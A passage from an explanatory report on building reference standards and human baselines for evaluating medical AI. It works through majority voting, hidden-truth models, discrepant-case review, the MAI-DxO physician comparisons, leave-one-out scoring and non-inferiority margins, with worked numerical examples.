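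Even after discussion, the second panel marked more images as positive than the first for five of the six findings, by 25 to 66 images per finding. An AI's measured sensitivity would therefore depend on which panel the evaluators used. Having a second panel grade part of the test set would show how large this effect is.

### Majority vote

If discussion is too expensive, the experts can vote. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of cases and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%, so the majority is right on 97.2%. With five such experts, the majority is right on 99.1%.

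Under these assumptions, three graders can reach the same accuracy with fewer readings if two read every case and the third reads only the cases on which those two differ. The first two are both right on 81% of cases and differ on 18%. The third decides 90% of those disagreements correctly, so the final decision is again right on 81% + 16.2% = 97.2% of cases. For 1,000 cases, this takes about 2,180 readings instead of 3,000.

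If three graders are each right 90% of the time and all err on the same cases, their majority is also right only 90% of the time, so the extra graders add nothing. Real panels fall between this extreme and full independence. Suppose 5% of cases mislead everyone, errors on the remaining cases are independent, and each grader is still right 90% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right on 94.2% of cases, and a panel of any size can be right on at most 95%.

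Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2020), in *As if sand were stone*, tested the independence formula on real readings. Thirteen radiologists examined 417 knee scans for two kinds of tear. Judged against the dataset's published labels, which the researchers took as correct, the radiologists were right 81% of the time on average. For three graders of that accuracy, the formula predicts that a majority will be right about 90% of the time. Across panels of different sizes, the formula systematically overestimated the accuracy of the voted labels. The researchers point out that doctors' errors coincide because they fail more often on difficult cases, and they advise treating the formula's answer as an upper limit.

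A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. If experts split evenly over an image, another expert will match the majority label about half the time, and so will someone who flips a coin. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that when the right answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than a random labeller. On a test set full of close votes, an AI could therefore match the experts' score without any of their skill. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting results separately for unanimous and split cases.

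### Estimating the hidden truth

A vote gives every grader equal weight, even if one is much better than the others. Hidden-truth models estimate how good each grader is and weight their answers accordingly, without using any known correct answers. The best-known model comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. It estimates how common each true answer is and, for each grader, how often they give each possible answer when a particular answer is true. For a yes-or-no question, this means the prevalence of "yes" and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. The usual procedure is:

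1. For each case, take the share of graders who said "yes" as a first guess at the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Estimate each grader's sensitivity by adding up these probabilities over the cases the grader called "yes" and dividing by their sum over all the cases the grader saw. Estimate specificity in the same way from the "no" answers, and prevalence from the average probability.
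3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In this example of step 3, the current estimates are that 20% of patients have the disease, that grader A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and that graders B and C each have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. A says "yes" to a case, and B and C say "no". If the patient has the disease, the probability of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3, which we multiply by the prevalence of 0.2 to get 0.0171. If the patient doesn't have the disease, the probability is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8, which we multiply by 0.8, the proportion of patients without the disease, to get 0.0102. The probability of disease is 0.0171/(0.0171 + 0.0102), or about 63%, so under the model A is more likely to be right than the majority.

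Researchers use the same idea for outlines drawn on images. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes STAPLE, a method that combines several people's outlines of a lesion into one, weighting each person by their estimated sensitivity and specificity.

With three graders, agreement alone can be enough to estimate each grader's accuracy. Their yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, and because the eight counts add up to a known total, they supply seven independent numbers. This matches the number of unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence. Two graders supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so many different sets of values fit equally well.

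In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of two graders or tests without knowing the true diagnoses, by using two groups of patients in which the disease is not equally common. Each group supplies three numbers, which gives six in total to estimate six unknowns, namely the sensitivity and specificity of each grader and the prevalence in each group. This only works if each grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups.

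All of these calculations assume independent errors, and they can go badly wrong without them. Suppose A and B trained together and always give the same answer, while C works independently. All three are right 90% of the time, and half of 1,000 patients have the disease. The counts will be:

| A and B say | C says | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 410 |
| Yes | No | 90 |
| No | Yes | 90 |
| No | No | 410 |

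A model that assumes independence can explain why A and B never differ only if neither ever makes a mistake, so it will estimate that A and B are right 100% of the time and C is right 82% of the time. The 100 cases that A and B got wrong will enter the reference standard with the wrong answer, and an AI that gets them right will lose marks. The model fits the counts perfectly, so the evaluators could not detect the error from the data.

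Graders who have never met can also make errors on the same images, because some images are harder than others. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) used the Dawid and Skene approach to simulate nine dermatologists' answers for each of about 25,000 skin images. The chance of each simulated mistake depended only on the image's diagnosis, not its appearance, which the paper acknowledges is a deliberate simplification. In real life, a blurred photograph of a mole will mislead more dermatologists than a sharp one.

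Hidden-truth models are most useful when graders differ a lot in skill, trained in different places, and each grade many cases. More elaborate versions allow for correlated errors, but they have more unknowns, so they need more graders or some known answers. If a hidden-truth model's answers differ much from the majority vote, evaluators should send those cases to adjudication or an external test before trusting either.

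### Keeping the spread of opinions

Sometimes experts still disagree after discussion because the image does not settle the question. Dermatologists often respond to such an image with a ranked list of possible conditions. Google researchers used to combine several dermatologists' lists into a single label. A condition earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, and the researchers treated the condition with the most points as the correct answer.

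Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, kept the uncertainty instead. Their method uses the lists to generate 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities for the 419 conditions in the dataset. If the AI suggests three conditions for an image, its score for that image is the share of the 1,000 sets in which one of those three is the most probable.

In one example from Stutz and colleagues, six dermatologists looked at the same lesion. Four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and five listed melanoma. One AI model suggested haemangioma and two kinds of mole, while another suggested haemangioma, melanoma and a mole. If the reference standard had been just "haemangioma", both models would have been right. Under the new scoring, the model that left out melanoma scored 0.70 and the other scored 1. When the researchers generated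 the probabilities a second way, the scores were 0.52 and 0.99.

At least a quarter of the images had substantial uncertainty about the leading condition. Scoring against single labels usually made the AI models look better than the new method did. Overall accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on which plausible set of answers the researchers used, which is enough to decide whether a system passes a threshold. The ranking of the four models also changed when a model had to name the two or three leading conditions exactly.

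The method has a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists, and nobody knows the right value. Accuracy fell considerably at lower levels of trust, so evaluators who chose the setting after seeing the results could pick the score they wanted. They should fix it beforehand or report results for a range of settings. The method also treats the dermatologists' opinions as independent, and it cannot distinguish disagreement caused by an ambiguous lesion from disagreement caused by unclear instructions.

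Another option is to score the decision instead of the diagnosis. When Stutz and colleagues grouped the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk, the labels became more certain on average, because two possible diagnoses often call for the same advice. Many images still had uncertain labels.

Single labels can also distort a system's settings. Some systems produce a list of diagnoses meant to include the right one with a stated frequency. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Stutz et al. (2023) used voted labels to set that frequency to 72%, but the lists fell short of it by 10% on average when the researchers compared them with the experts' own annotations.

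Some AI systems output a probability, which evaluators can compare with the share of experts who said "yes". Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested AI models on 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. They used majority labels for questions on which people mostly agreed, such as whether a post was political. For disputed questions, such as whether a post was intolerant, they used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the AI's probability and the share of people who said "yes". If three of five people call a post intolerant, an AI that outputs 60% has an error of zero and an AI that outputs 100% has an error of 0.16. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 model tied on the political question, but on intolerance the larger version had nearly twice the error of the smaller one, 0.31 against 0.17.

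A pass threshold based on a spread of expert opinions must take into account the highest score an AI could get. Suppose the AI answers yes or no for each image, and its score is the share of experts who agree with it. If seven of ten experts say "yes", the highest possible score for that image is 70%. If the experts are unanimous on half the images in a test set and split seven to three on the other half, the highest possible overall score is 85%, so no system could meet a threshold of 90%.

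Keeping the spread of expert judgments makes most sense when reasonable experts would still disagree after seeing all the available evidence. It is less suitable when the disagreement comes from slips, because a grader's typing error would count as a minority opinion.

### Letting the AI vote on the truth

The AI being tested should have no part in producing the reference standard, however the evaluators combine the experts' answers. Critics of *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* objected that it broke this rule. The study had 11 radiologists and one AI system look for abnormalities in 50 sets of X-rays. Each set had between five and six radiologists' reports on average, and a finding counted as abnormal if at least half of the observers, including the AI, called it abnormal.

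Suppose a reference standard is set by a majority vote that includes the AI, with ties counted as abnormal. If three of five radiologists call a finding on an X-ray normal and two call it abnormal, the AI is scored correct whichever answer it gives. Answering "normal" makes the vote four to two for normal, and answering "abnormal" makes it a three-three tie, which counts as abnormal.

The radiologists also voted on the findings used to score them, so they got a similar advantage. This makes the comparison between them and the AI fairer than it first looks, but it inflates everyone's accuracy and makes it harder to tell good observers from bad ones. The AI's reported accuracy of 90.2%, just behind the best radiologist's 91.0%, should therefore not be compared with a pass threshold. Its sensitivity was only 68.8%, even with the benefit of its own vote.

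The researchers accepted that the consensus could be wrong in ambiguous cases, but defended it as a way to use the wisdom of the crowd instead of relying on a single expert. They could have kept that benefit by taking the majority of the radiologists alone, and scored each radiologist against the majority of the others.

The same fault can arise less visibly when graders see the AI's answer before they give their own. Some will follow it, so the AI's answer will influence the reference standard even if it isn't counted as a vote.

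### Re-examining only the disagreements

Evaluators who have thousands of cases and little expert time often compare the AI's answers with the doctors' original reports and re-examine only the cases where the two differ. Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, did this with 3,316 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The AI and the radiologist agreed that 633 patients had a clot and 2,588 did not. The researchers accepted these answers as correct and had experts review the other 95 scans. They reported a sensitivity of 96.8% for the AI and 91.6% for the radiologists.

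An invented example shows the problem. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have a clot and 800 do not:

| | Patients with a clot | Patients without a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "clot" | 150 | 10 |
| Only the AI says "clot" | 20 | 10 |
| Only the radiologist says "clot" | 10 | 10 |
| Both say "no clot" | 20 | 770 |

The AI finds 170 of the 200 clots, a sensitivity of 85%, and the radiologist finds 160, or 80%. Suppose the evaluators re-examine only the 50 cases where the two disagree, and judge every one correctly. They will still count the 10 shared false alarms as clots and leave out the 20 clots that both missed. By their count there are 190 clots, of which the AI found 180 and the radiologist 170, so the AI's sensitivity appears to be 94.7% and the radiologist's 89.5%. If the pass threshold is 90%, the AI passes when it should fail.

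Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not rechecked the scans on which both sides agreed, but argued that errors made by both sides would not affect the comparison between them. This is roughly right, since the AI's lead in the example is 5.3 percentage points instead of 5. But shared errors do affect the sensitivities themselves, which a hospital needs to know if it requires a minimum sensitivity. If a careful re-reading had found clots in 40 of the 2,588 scans that both sides had cleared, the AI's sensitivity would have been about 92% instead of 96.8%.

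Evaluators can fix this by also reviewing a random sample of the agreements. In the invented example, they might review all 50 disagreements, 80 of the 160 cases where both reported a clot and 200 of the 790 where neither did. They would expect to find about five false alarms among the 80 and five missed clots among the 200. Scaling these up to the full groups gives 10 false alarms and about 20 missed clots, which brings the AI's estimated sensitivity back to 85%.

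This estimate is still imprecise. Five missed clots in a sample of 200 are compatible with about 6 to 45 in the full 790, so the AI's true sensitivity could be between 75% and 91%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the cases that both sides cleared, so any extra reviewing time should go there.

The reviewers also need to work blind. In the study of lung scans, reviewers could see both the radiologist's report and the AI's output, and either could have swayed them. It is better to mix the agreements with the disagreements, remove both answers and have the reviewers read each scan as if it were new. More than one expert should read the agreements, with an external test where possible, because a single reviewer may well repeat a mistake that the AI and the first expert shared. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports a kappa between dermatologists' answers and the reference labels of 0.61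 on ordinary skin images and 0.08 on images that AI models had consistently misclassified.

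## Measuring human error on the same cases

A human baseline is the performance of human experts on the same cases as the AI, scored against the same reference standard. It shows how well current practice works, which most people want to know before replacing it with software. An error rate borrowed from another study is a poor substitute, because experts' scores depend heavily on the cases. In Microsoft's tests of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, physicians with reference books solved 36% of a set of very hard cases, while physicians solved 47% of a more ordinary set.

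Even on a fixed set of cases, the human baseline depends on which experts take part, what they may look up, how long they have and how the evaluators summarise their scores. Critics of Microsoft's MAI-DxO evaluation objected to most of these choices, and Microsoft later changed some of them.

### Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors with different jobs, such as arguing against the leading diagnosis or tracking the cost of tests. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* on 304 teaching puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The system or a physician then asks questions and orders tests, and a second language model replies from the full case file. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point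 scale. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores at least 4, meaning the patient's care would be largely the same as under the published diagnosis.

The human baseline came from 21 generalists in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same text interface, with no limit on time or tests, but they could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They were right 19.9% of the time on average, and the best reached 41%. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO reached 85.5%.

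The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while MAI-DxO's 85.5% covers all 304. This probably made MAI-DxO look slightly worse, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. The automatic grading can't explain the gap either. Physicians at Microsoft regraded 56 diagnoses from the physicians in the study and 56 from MAI-DxO, and disagreed with the automatic grader on only five of the 112, mostly because they found it too strict.

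Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that bold claims about the system rested on research that had not been peer reviewed. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the generalists had worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or specialists. *Science* published a new version of the study on 22 October 2026 (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). It added physicians who could consult references and a second set of cases from emergency departments. The 2026 scores below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

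| Cases | Human baseline | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, 2025 version | Average, no references | 19.9% | 85.5% |
| Complex, 2025 version | Best physician, no references | 41% | 85.5% |
| Complex, 2026 version | No references | 22% | 83% |
| Complex, 2026 version | Textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency department, 2026 version | Individual physicians | 47% | 80% |

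References raised the physicians' scores by 14 points. If the pass threshold were "at least as good as a generalist", an AI that solved 30% of the complex cases would pass if the physicians worked without references but fail if they could use them. MAI-DxO's lead is large enough that it would pass whichever comparison is used.

### Which experts, and under what conditions

None of the baselines in the table includes specialists, although hospitals would normally refer such difficult patients to them. Nori and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that no single doctor could master such a wide range of cases. They left open whether to compare AI systems with individual physicians or with a hospital's whole team. The 2026 version again used individual physicians.

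An AI system should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the work. For a remote clinic with nobody to refer patients to, generalists are a fair baseline, and a system that solved 50% of these cases would be a large improvement. A teaching hospital needs to know how often its specialists would solve them, which it can't learn from the study. It can't learn this from the published cases either, because a case becomes a teaching puzzle only after somebody has worked out the answer.

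Specialist baselines are feasible. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 27 mid-level and 15 senior orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases as the AI. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* used one group of four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of practice and another of six physicians, ranging from a newly licensed doctor to a specialist with 15 years' experience. If a study reports such groups separately, a hospital can take its baseline from the group most like its own staff.

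*Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its best AI model with three medical students and one attending physician. A threshold based on the physician's score would depend on one person's strengths and weaknesses, however many questions the test contained.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tested physicians under the same conditions as the AI. Identical conditions can favour the AI, because language models normally work through text chat, while doctors are used to seeing the patient. Such conditions make sense for comparing performance on a given task. But a pass threshold is usually meant to protect patients from getting worse care than they get now, so the baseline should come from doctors who have their usual books, records, software and colleagues.

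Nori and colleagues had good reason to ban searches, because the cases were online and a search might have turned up the answer. Search engines also show AI-written summaries, so the human baseline could have become partly an AI baseline. A hospital can avoid the first problem by testing on its own unpublished cases. The second is harder to avoid. If the hospital's doctors use AI tools every day, their normal performance includes that help, so evaluators should probably measure them both with and without it.

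Diagnosis also tends to get easier during a patient's stay, as test results arrive. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study of real emergency patients in Boston, which graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three moments between triage and admission to the hospital. Software meant for triage should be compared with doctors who have only the information available at triage, because a baseline measured at admission would make the threshold too strict.

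How much time experts take, and how carefully they work, can raise or lower the human baseline. Nori and colleagues set no time limit, but they asked physicians to finish as many cases as possible during the study. The physicians averaged 11.8 minutes per case, and some may have hurried. The retina specialists in Krause and colleagues' study said they had worked more precisely than in everyday practice. Suppose radiologists find 90% of blood clots when they can take their time and 85% on a busy night shift. Requiring the AI to find as many clots as radiologists do could then mean a threshold of either 90% or 85%. For software used on the night shift, 85% matches what patients get now, though a hospital may reasonably require more.

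Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and physicians will independently evaluate the same patients. This should give a more realistic baseline than the 304 simulated cases, and it should include people with nothing seriously wrong. The simulated cases included no such people, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Their baseline can therefore support a requirement for finding disease but not for clearing healthy patients.

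### The average expert, the best one or a panel

Suppose three experts are right on 86%, 90% and 94% of cases, with independent errors. Per 1,000 cases, the average expert makes 100 mistakes, the best expert makes 60, and a majority vote of the three is wrong on 27. "As good as our experts" could mean matching any of these, and matching the majority vote allows about a quarter as many mistakes as matching the average expert.

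The experts' average error rate is the natural choice when the AI would replace a single reading that any of them might have done. The average should give more weight to experts who read more cases, since they see more of the patients. If a panel makes the decision now, the AI should have to match the panel. Otherwise a hospital could replace three doctors with software that is only as good as one of them and call it expert-level.

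Requiring the AI to beat the best expert sets a threshold that depends partly on luck. The physicians in the 2025 study completed about 36 cases each. If all 21 had been equally skilled, with a 20% chance of solving any case, the highest score would still have averaged about 33%. The actual best score was 41%, so that physician was probably better than most, though perhaps not by 21 points. Evaluators who want to use the best expert should choose that person using half of the cases and measure the baseline on the other half.

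The same data could also have provided a rough baseline for a panel of physicians. The physicians gave 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, or nearly 14 per case, which is enough to estimate how often a small group would have had the right answer among its suggestions. A real team would do somewhat worse than this estimate if discussion led it to reject the right answer, or better if discussion produced a right answer that no member had thought of alone.

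### Leaving out each expert's own vote

Expert time is scarce, so the same people often supply both the reference standard and the human baseline, as they did in the veterinary X-ray study. Each expert is then scored against a standard that includes their own vote, and a short calculation shows how much this raises their score.

If three graders are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and we treat their majority answer as correct, a grader loses a mark only when both of the others give the opposite answer. This happens when the grader is wrong and the others are right (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1% of cases), or when the grader is right and the others are wrong (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9%). Each grader therefore scores 91.0%.

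An outsider who is also right 90% of the time, such as a fourth doctor or an AI, scores 87.8% against the majority. The majority is right on 97.2% of cases, so the outsider agrees with it on the 87.48% of cases where both are right (0.9 × 0.972) and the 0.28% where both are wrong (0.1 × 0.028).

The outsider is exactly as accurate as the graders but scores 3.2 points lower, only because the graders vote on their own answers. An AI would need to be right on 93.4% of cases to score 91.0% against this panel, so a threshold meant to make it match the experts would require it to make about a third fewer errors than they do.

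The artefact shrinks as the panel grows and gets much worse when the graders are less accurate:

| Graders on the panel | Each is right | Score with own vote | Equally accurate outsider | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 91.0% | 87.8% | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 90% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 80% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 10.2 points |

In a leave-one-out comparison, the evaluators take one expert out of the panel and score both that expert and the AI against the remaining experts. They repeat this for every expert, then compare the experts' average score with the AI's.

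Four graders are a convenient number because each can be scored against the majority of the other three. If all four are right 90% of the time, the experts score 87.8% on average, and so does an equally accurate AI. With three graders, each is scored against only two others, who will disagree on 18% of cases. If the evaluators dropped those cases, the experts and the AI would both score 89.0% on the rest, but the dropped cases are likely to include many of the hardest. It would be better to ask another expert to settle the disagreements.

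Experts who are 90% accurate score 87.8% against this particular kind of panel, so the evaluators should not use 87.8% as the expert score on a test with a different reference standard.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* contains a large-scale example of the own-vote problem. It compares an AI system with doctors on about 200,000 mammograms, each read by two doctors, with a further opinion where they disagreed. No independent doctor's reading was available, so the researchers simulated one by drawing at random from the labels behind the reference standard. The simulated doctor therefore automatically scored 100% whenever the original doctors had agreed. This means its 41-point lead over the AI in overall accuracy is not a fair measure of how much better doctors are.

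### When experts and non-experts look alike

The main argument of *The Illusion of AI Expertise* does not depend on the mammograms. When experts are evenly split, another expert can do no better than a coin toss, and the paper works out the expected score at other levels of agreement. If 60% of radiologists would call an X-ray abnormal, another radiologist from the same group has a 60% chance of giving the majority answer. An expert's expected score is therefore the average level of agreement among experts, while a coin's stays at 50%.

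For example, on a test of 100 cases with 60% agreement on each, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. With 90% agreement, the chance is 99%. An 80% threshold would therefore fail almost every expert on the first test and pass almost every expert on the second.

The researchers checked the argument on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had set the reference standard by majority vote, and three others provided the human baseline, so nobody voted on their own answers. These are the accuracy scores of the three radiologists and of Gemini 3, a general-purpose Google model that newer ones have since replaced, at spotting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers:

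| Vote among the five | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% |

The model trailed the radiologists by 5 points on the cases with the closest votes and by 26 points on the unanimous ones. The close cases were also misleading for comparing models, because the older Gemini 2.5 beat Gemini 3 on them but did worse than Gemini 3 on the unanimous cases.

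The argument assumes that a split vote reflects a difficult case. If the split came from slips instead, another expert would agree with the majority much more often than the vote suggests. With five graders who are each right 90% of the time on clear-cut cases, slips would occasionally produce a 3-to-2 vote, and a sixth grader with the same accuracy would match the majority 82% of the time. Across all the findings in the X-ray study, the three extra radiologists matched the majority in 3-to-2 votes only 63% of the time. So most of those X-rays were probably hard to judge, and the assumption looks reasonable there. In a task where slips are common, close votes would still help to distinguish experts from non-experts.

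Splitting the results also leaves fewer cases in each group, which can itself create gaps in the scores. For enlarged hearts, the paper reports F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right. Gemini 3 was only 0.02 behind the radiologists overall but 0.35 behind on the 162 unanimous X-rays, of which only six showed an enlarged heart. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms. Finding one more would have raised its F1 from 0.35 to 0.42, and finding one fewer would have lowered it to 0.27. The false alarms are a real weakness, but six patients are far too few to show whether the model misses more enlarged hearts than a radiologist does.

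For yes-or-no tasks, the researchers also propose treating an overall score below 80% as unreliable evidence of a model's quality unless evaluators consider how strongly the experts agreed, how many cases there were and how many were positive. Their own data suggest that 80% is a poor dividing line. Gemini 3 scored only 72% on support devices, yet the overall figures correctly showed that it was much worse than the radiologists, who scored 93%. It scored 91% on X-rays where the experts agreed unanimously about whether the heart was enlarged, but answering "no" every time would have scored 96%. The number of cases matters too, because someone answering by coin toss has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right.

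A score below 80% is a good reason to look more closely. But evaluators who already have several grades per case should separate the unanimous cases from the split ones whatever the overall score, since this needs no new grading. They could then require the AI to match the experts on the unanimous cases, and arrange an external test for as many of the split cases as they can afford. If they looked only at the unanimous cases, they would learn nothing about how the AI behaves on the patients whom doctors find hardest to diagnose.

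### What to record about a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for the chemical and biological tests that AI developers run on their models, includes a short checklist for human baselines. Most of it applies equally well to medicine. It asks developers to report:

- how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how the developers recruited them
- how the people scored, and how their test differed from the AI's
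- why the developers chose their summary of the human scores, if it is neither the average nor the same measure they used for the AI
- the conditions of the human test, including what resources people could use
- if there was no human baseline, why not, and what the developers used instead

Nori and colleagues' preprint does well on many of these points. It gives the physicians' experience and type of practice, explains the ban on searches, and states that the physicians saw only 56 of the cases. That information allowed critics to argue about whether the comparison was fair.

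Other developers have been less thorough. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked spring 2025 reports by three leading AI developers against the whole standard. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and some details appeared in none of the reports.

For a pass threshold, the record should also state whether any of the baseline experts helped set the reference standard, and how closely the graders agreed on each case. Better still, the evaluators can give the auditor every expert's anonymized answer to every case. The auditor can then recalculate the baseline for the average expert, the best expert or a panel, and see whether the AI would still have passed.

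## Testing whether the AI can stand in for an expert

The human baseline and the AI's score are both estimates from a limited number of cases. If radiologists found 90% of the blood clots in a test set and the AI found 88%, the AI may be as good as they are, or it may be much worse. The evaluators need to decide how large a shortfall they will accept and how sure they must be that the true shortfall is smaller. If they have a trustworthy reference standard, they can then use a non-inferiority test to check whether the AI meets these requirements. If they don't, they can compare how much the AI disagrees with the experts to how much the experts disagree with each other.

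### Non-inferiority

The evaluators first choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall against the human baseline that still counts as a pass. Suppose they choose 5 percentage points of sensitivity. The null hypothesis is that the AI's true shortfall is 5 points or more, and the alternative is that it is less than 5 points. The evaluators then calculate an upper confidence bound for the shortfall, usually at 95%. The AI passes only if this bound is below 5 points, so it fails by default if they haven't tested it properly.

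If the radiologist and the AI read the same *n* patients with clots, the shortfall is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, where *b* is the number of clots only the radiologist found and *c* is the number only the AI found. Its standard error is approximately √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, and the upper bound is the shortfall plus 1.645 standard errors. With 500 patients, *b* = 37 and *c* = 27, the shortfall is 2 points, the standard error is 1.6 points and the bound is 2 + 1.645 × 1.6 = 4.6 points, so the AI passes.

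Here is that invented study next to a smaller and a larger one:

| | Small study | Medium study | Large study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Radiologist's sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| AI's sensitivity | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Only the radiologist found the clot | 7 | 37 | 370 |
| Only the AI found the clot | 2 | 27 | 270 |
| Upper bound on the shortfall | 19.6 points | 4.6 points | 2.8 points |
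| Statistically significant difference? | No | No | Yes |
| Passes with a 5-point margin? | No | Yes | Yes |

The small study shows why "no significant difference" should not count as a pass. The AI missed twice as many clots as the radiologist, but 50 patients are too few to rule out chance. A rule that accepted this result would reward developers for running small studies. In the large study, the AI is almost certainly a little worse than the radiologist, but it passes because the evaluators had already decided that a shortfall of this size was acceptable.

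Proving non-inferiority takes a lot of patients. Suppose the AI is exactly as good as the radiologist, and only one of them finds the clot in 13% of patients, as in the medium study. With a margin of 5 points, the evaluators would need about 320 patients with clots for the AI to have an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 2.5 points, they would need about 1,300. They would also need a separate test for specificity, on patients without clots. If several radiologists supply the baseline, the calculation has to allow for differences between radiologists as well as between patients, or the result will apply only to the radiologists who took part.

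The margin should depend on how much harm the extra errors would do. If radiologists miss 10 clots in every 100, even a five-point margin allows the AI to miss almost 15.

Rules that treat "no significant difference" as a pass are still in use. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares an AI judge with three senior physicians on 159 answers. Each physician was scored against the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements, which is a sound leave-one-out design. But the AI judge would pass if its score was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. With three physicians, the first condition can pass a judge that did worse than two of them. The second is easier to meet in a smaller test, because the interval is wider.

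### Swapping one reader for the AI

A non-inferiority test on sensitivity needs to know who had a clot. For measurements such as the angle of a joint, there may be no true value to check against, only several experts' readings. The statistician Nancy Obuchowski and colleagues proposed the individual equivalence index for this kind of problem. Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, in *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

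γ = E(*T* − *R*′)² − E(*R* − *R*′)²

The formula γ = E(*T* − *R*)² − E(*R* − *R*′)² compares a new measurement method with an existing one. *R* and *R*′ are two measurements of the same patient by the existing method, *T* is a measurement by the new one, and E means the average. To test an AI, evaluators can let *R* and *R*′ be two experts' readings and *T* the AI's. The first term is then the average squared gap between the AI and an expert, and the second is the average squared gap between two experts. If γ is zero, replacing one of the experts with the AI doesn't change the average squared gap.

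The index can compare the AI's accuracy with an expert's without a true value because the experts' errors partly cancel out. Suppose these errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the AI's. The average squared gap between two experts is then twice one expert's mean squared error. The average squared gap between the AI and an expert is the AI's mean squared error plus one expert's. Subtracting the first gap from the second leaves the AI's mean squared error minus an expert's.

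In *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, Handa, Faria and colleagues (2026) used the method to compare two X-ray views of children's hips. The steps would be the same for testing an AI. Three radiologists and an orthopaedic surgeon measured the slope of the hip socket in 100 children on both views. The mean squared difference was 10.1 square degrees when both measurements came from the standard view and 14.4 when one came from each view. The index is the difference between these two values, 4.3 square degrees, and its square root is 2.07 degrees.

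The researchers had set a margin of 3 degrees for this square root before the analysis. They used a bootstrap to get a confidence bound, drawing 10,000 new samples of children at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the index each time. The upper 95% bound was 2.34 degrees, so they declared the views interchangeable.

The 3-degree margin is easy to misread. Switching views raised the typical gap between two measurements (the square root of the mean squared difference) only from 3.2 to 3.8 degrees, although Handa and colleagues interpret 2.07 degrees as the extra difference caused by the switch. On the same scale, a 3-degree margin would have allowed the typical gap to rise to 4.4 degrees. Anyone who borrows the method should convert the margin into a typical gap before asking doctors whether it is acceptable.

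The paper also describes the pairs of measurements as coming from "random readers" in one place and the "same readers" in another. The distinction matters for an AI because people usually agree more closely with their own earlier readings than with a colleague's. Matching one expert's consistency with themselves would therefore be a stricter test than matching the agreement between two experts.

### Ratios and outlines

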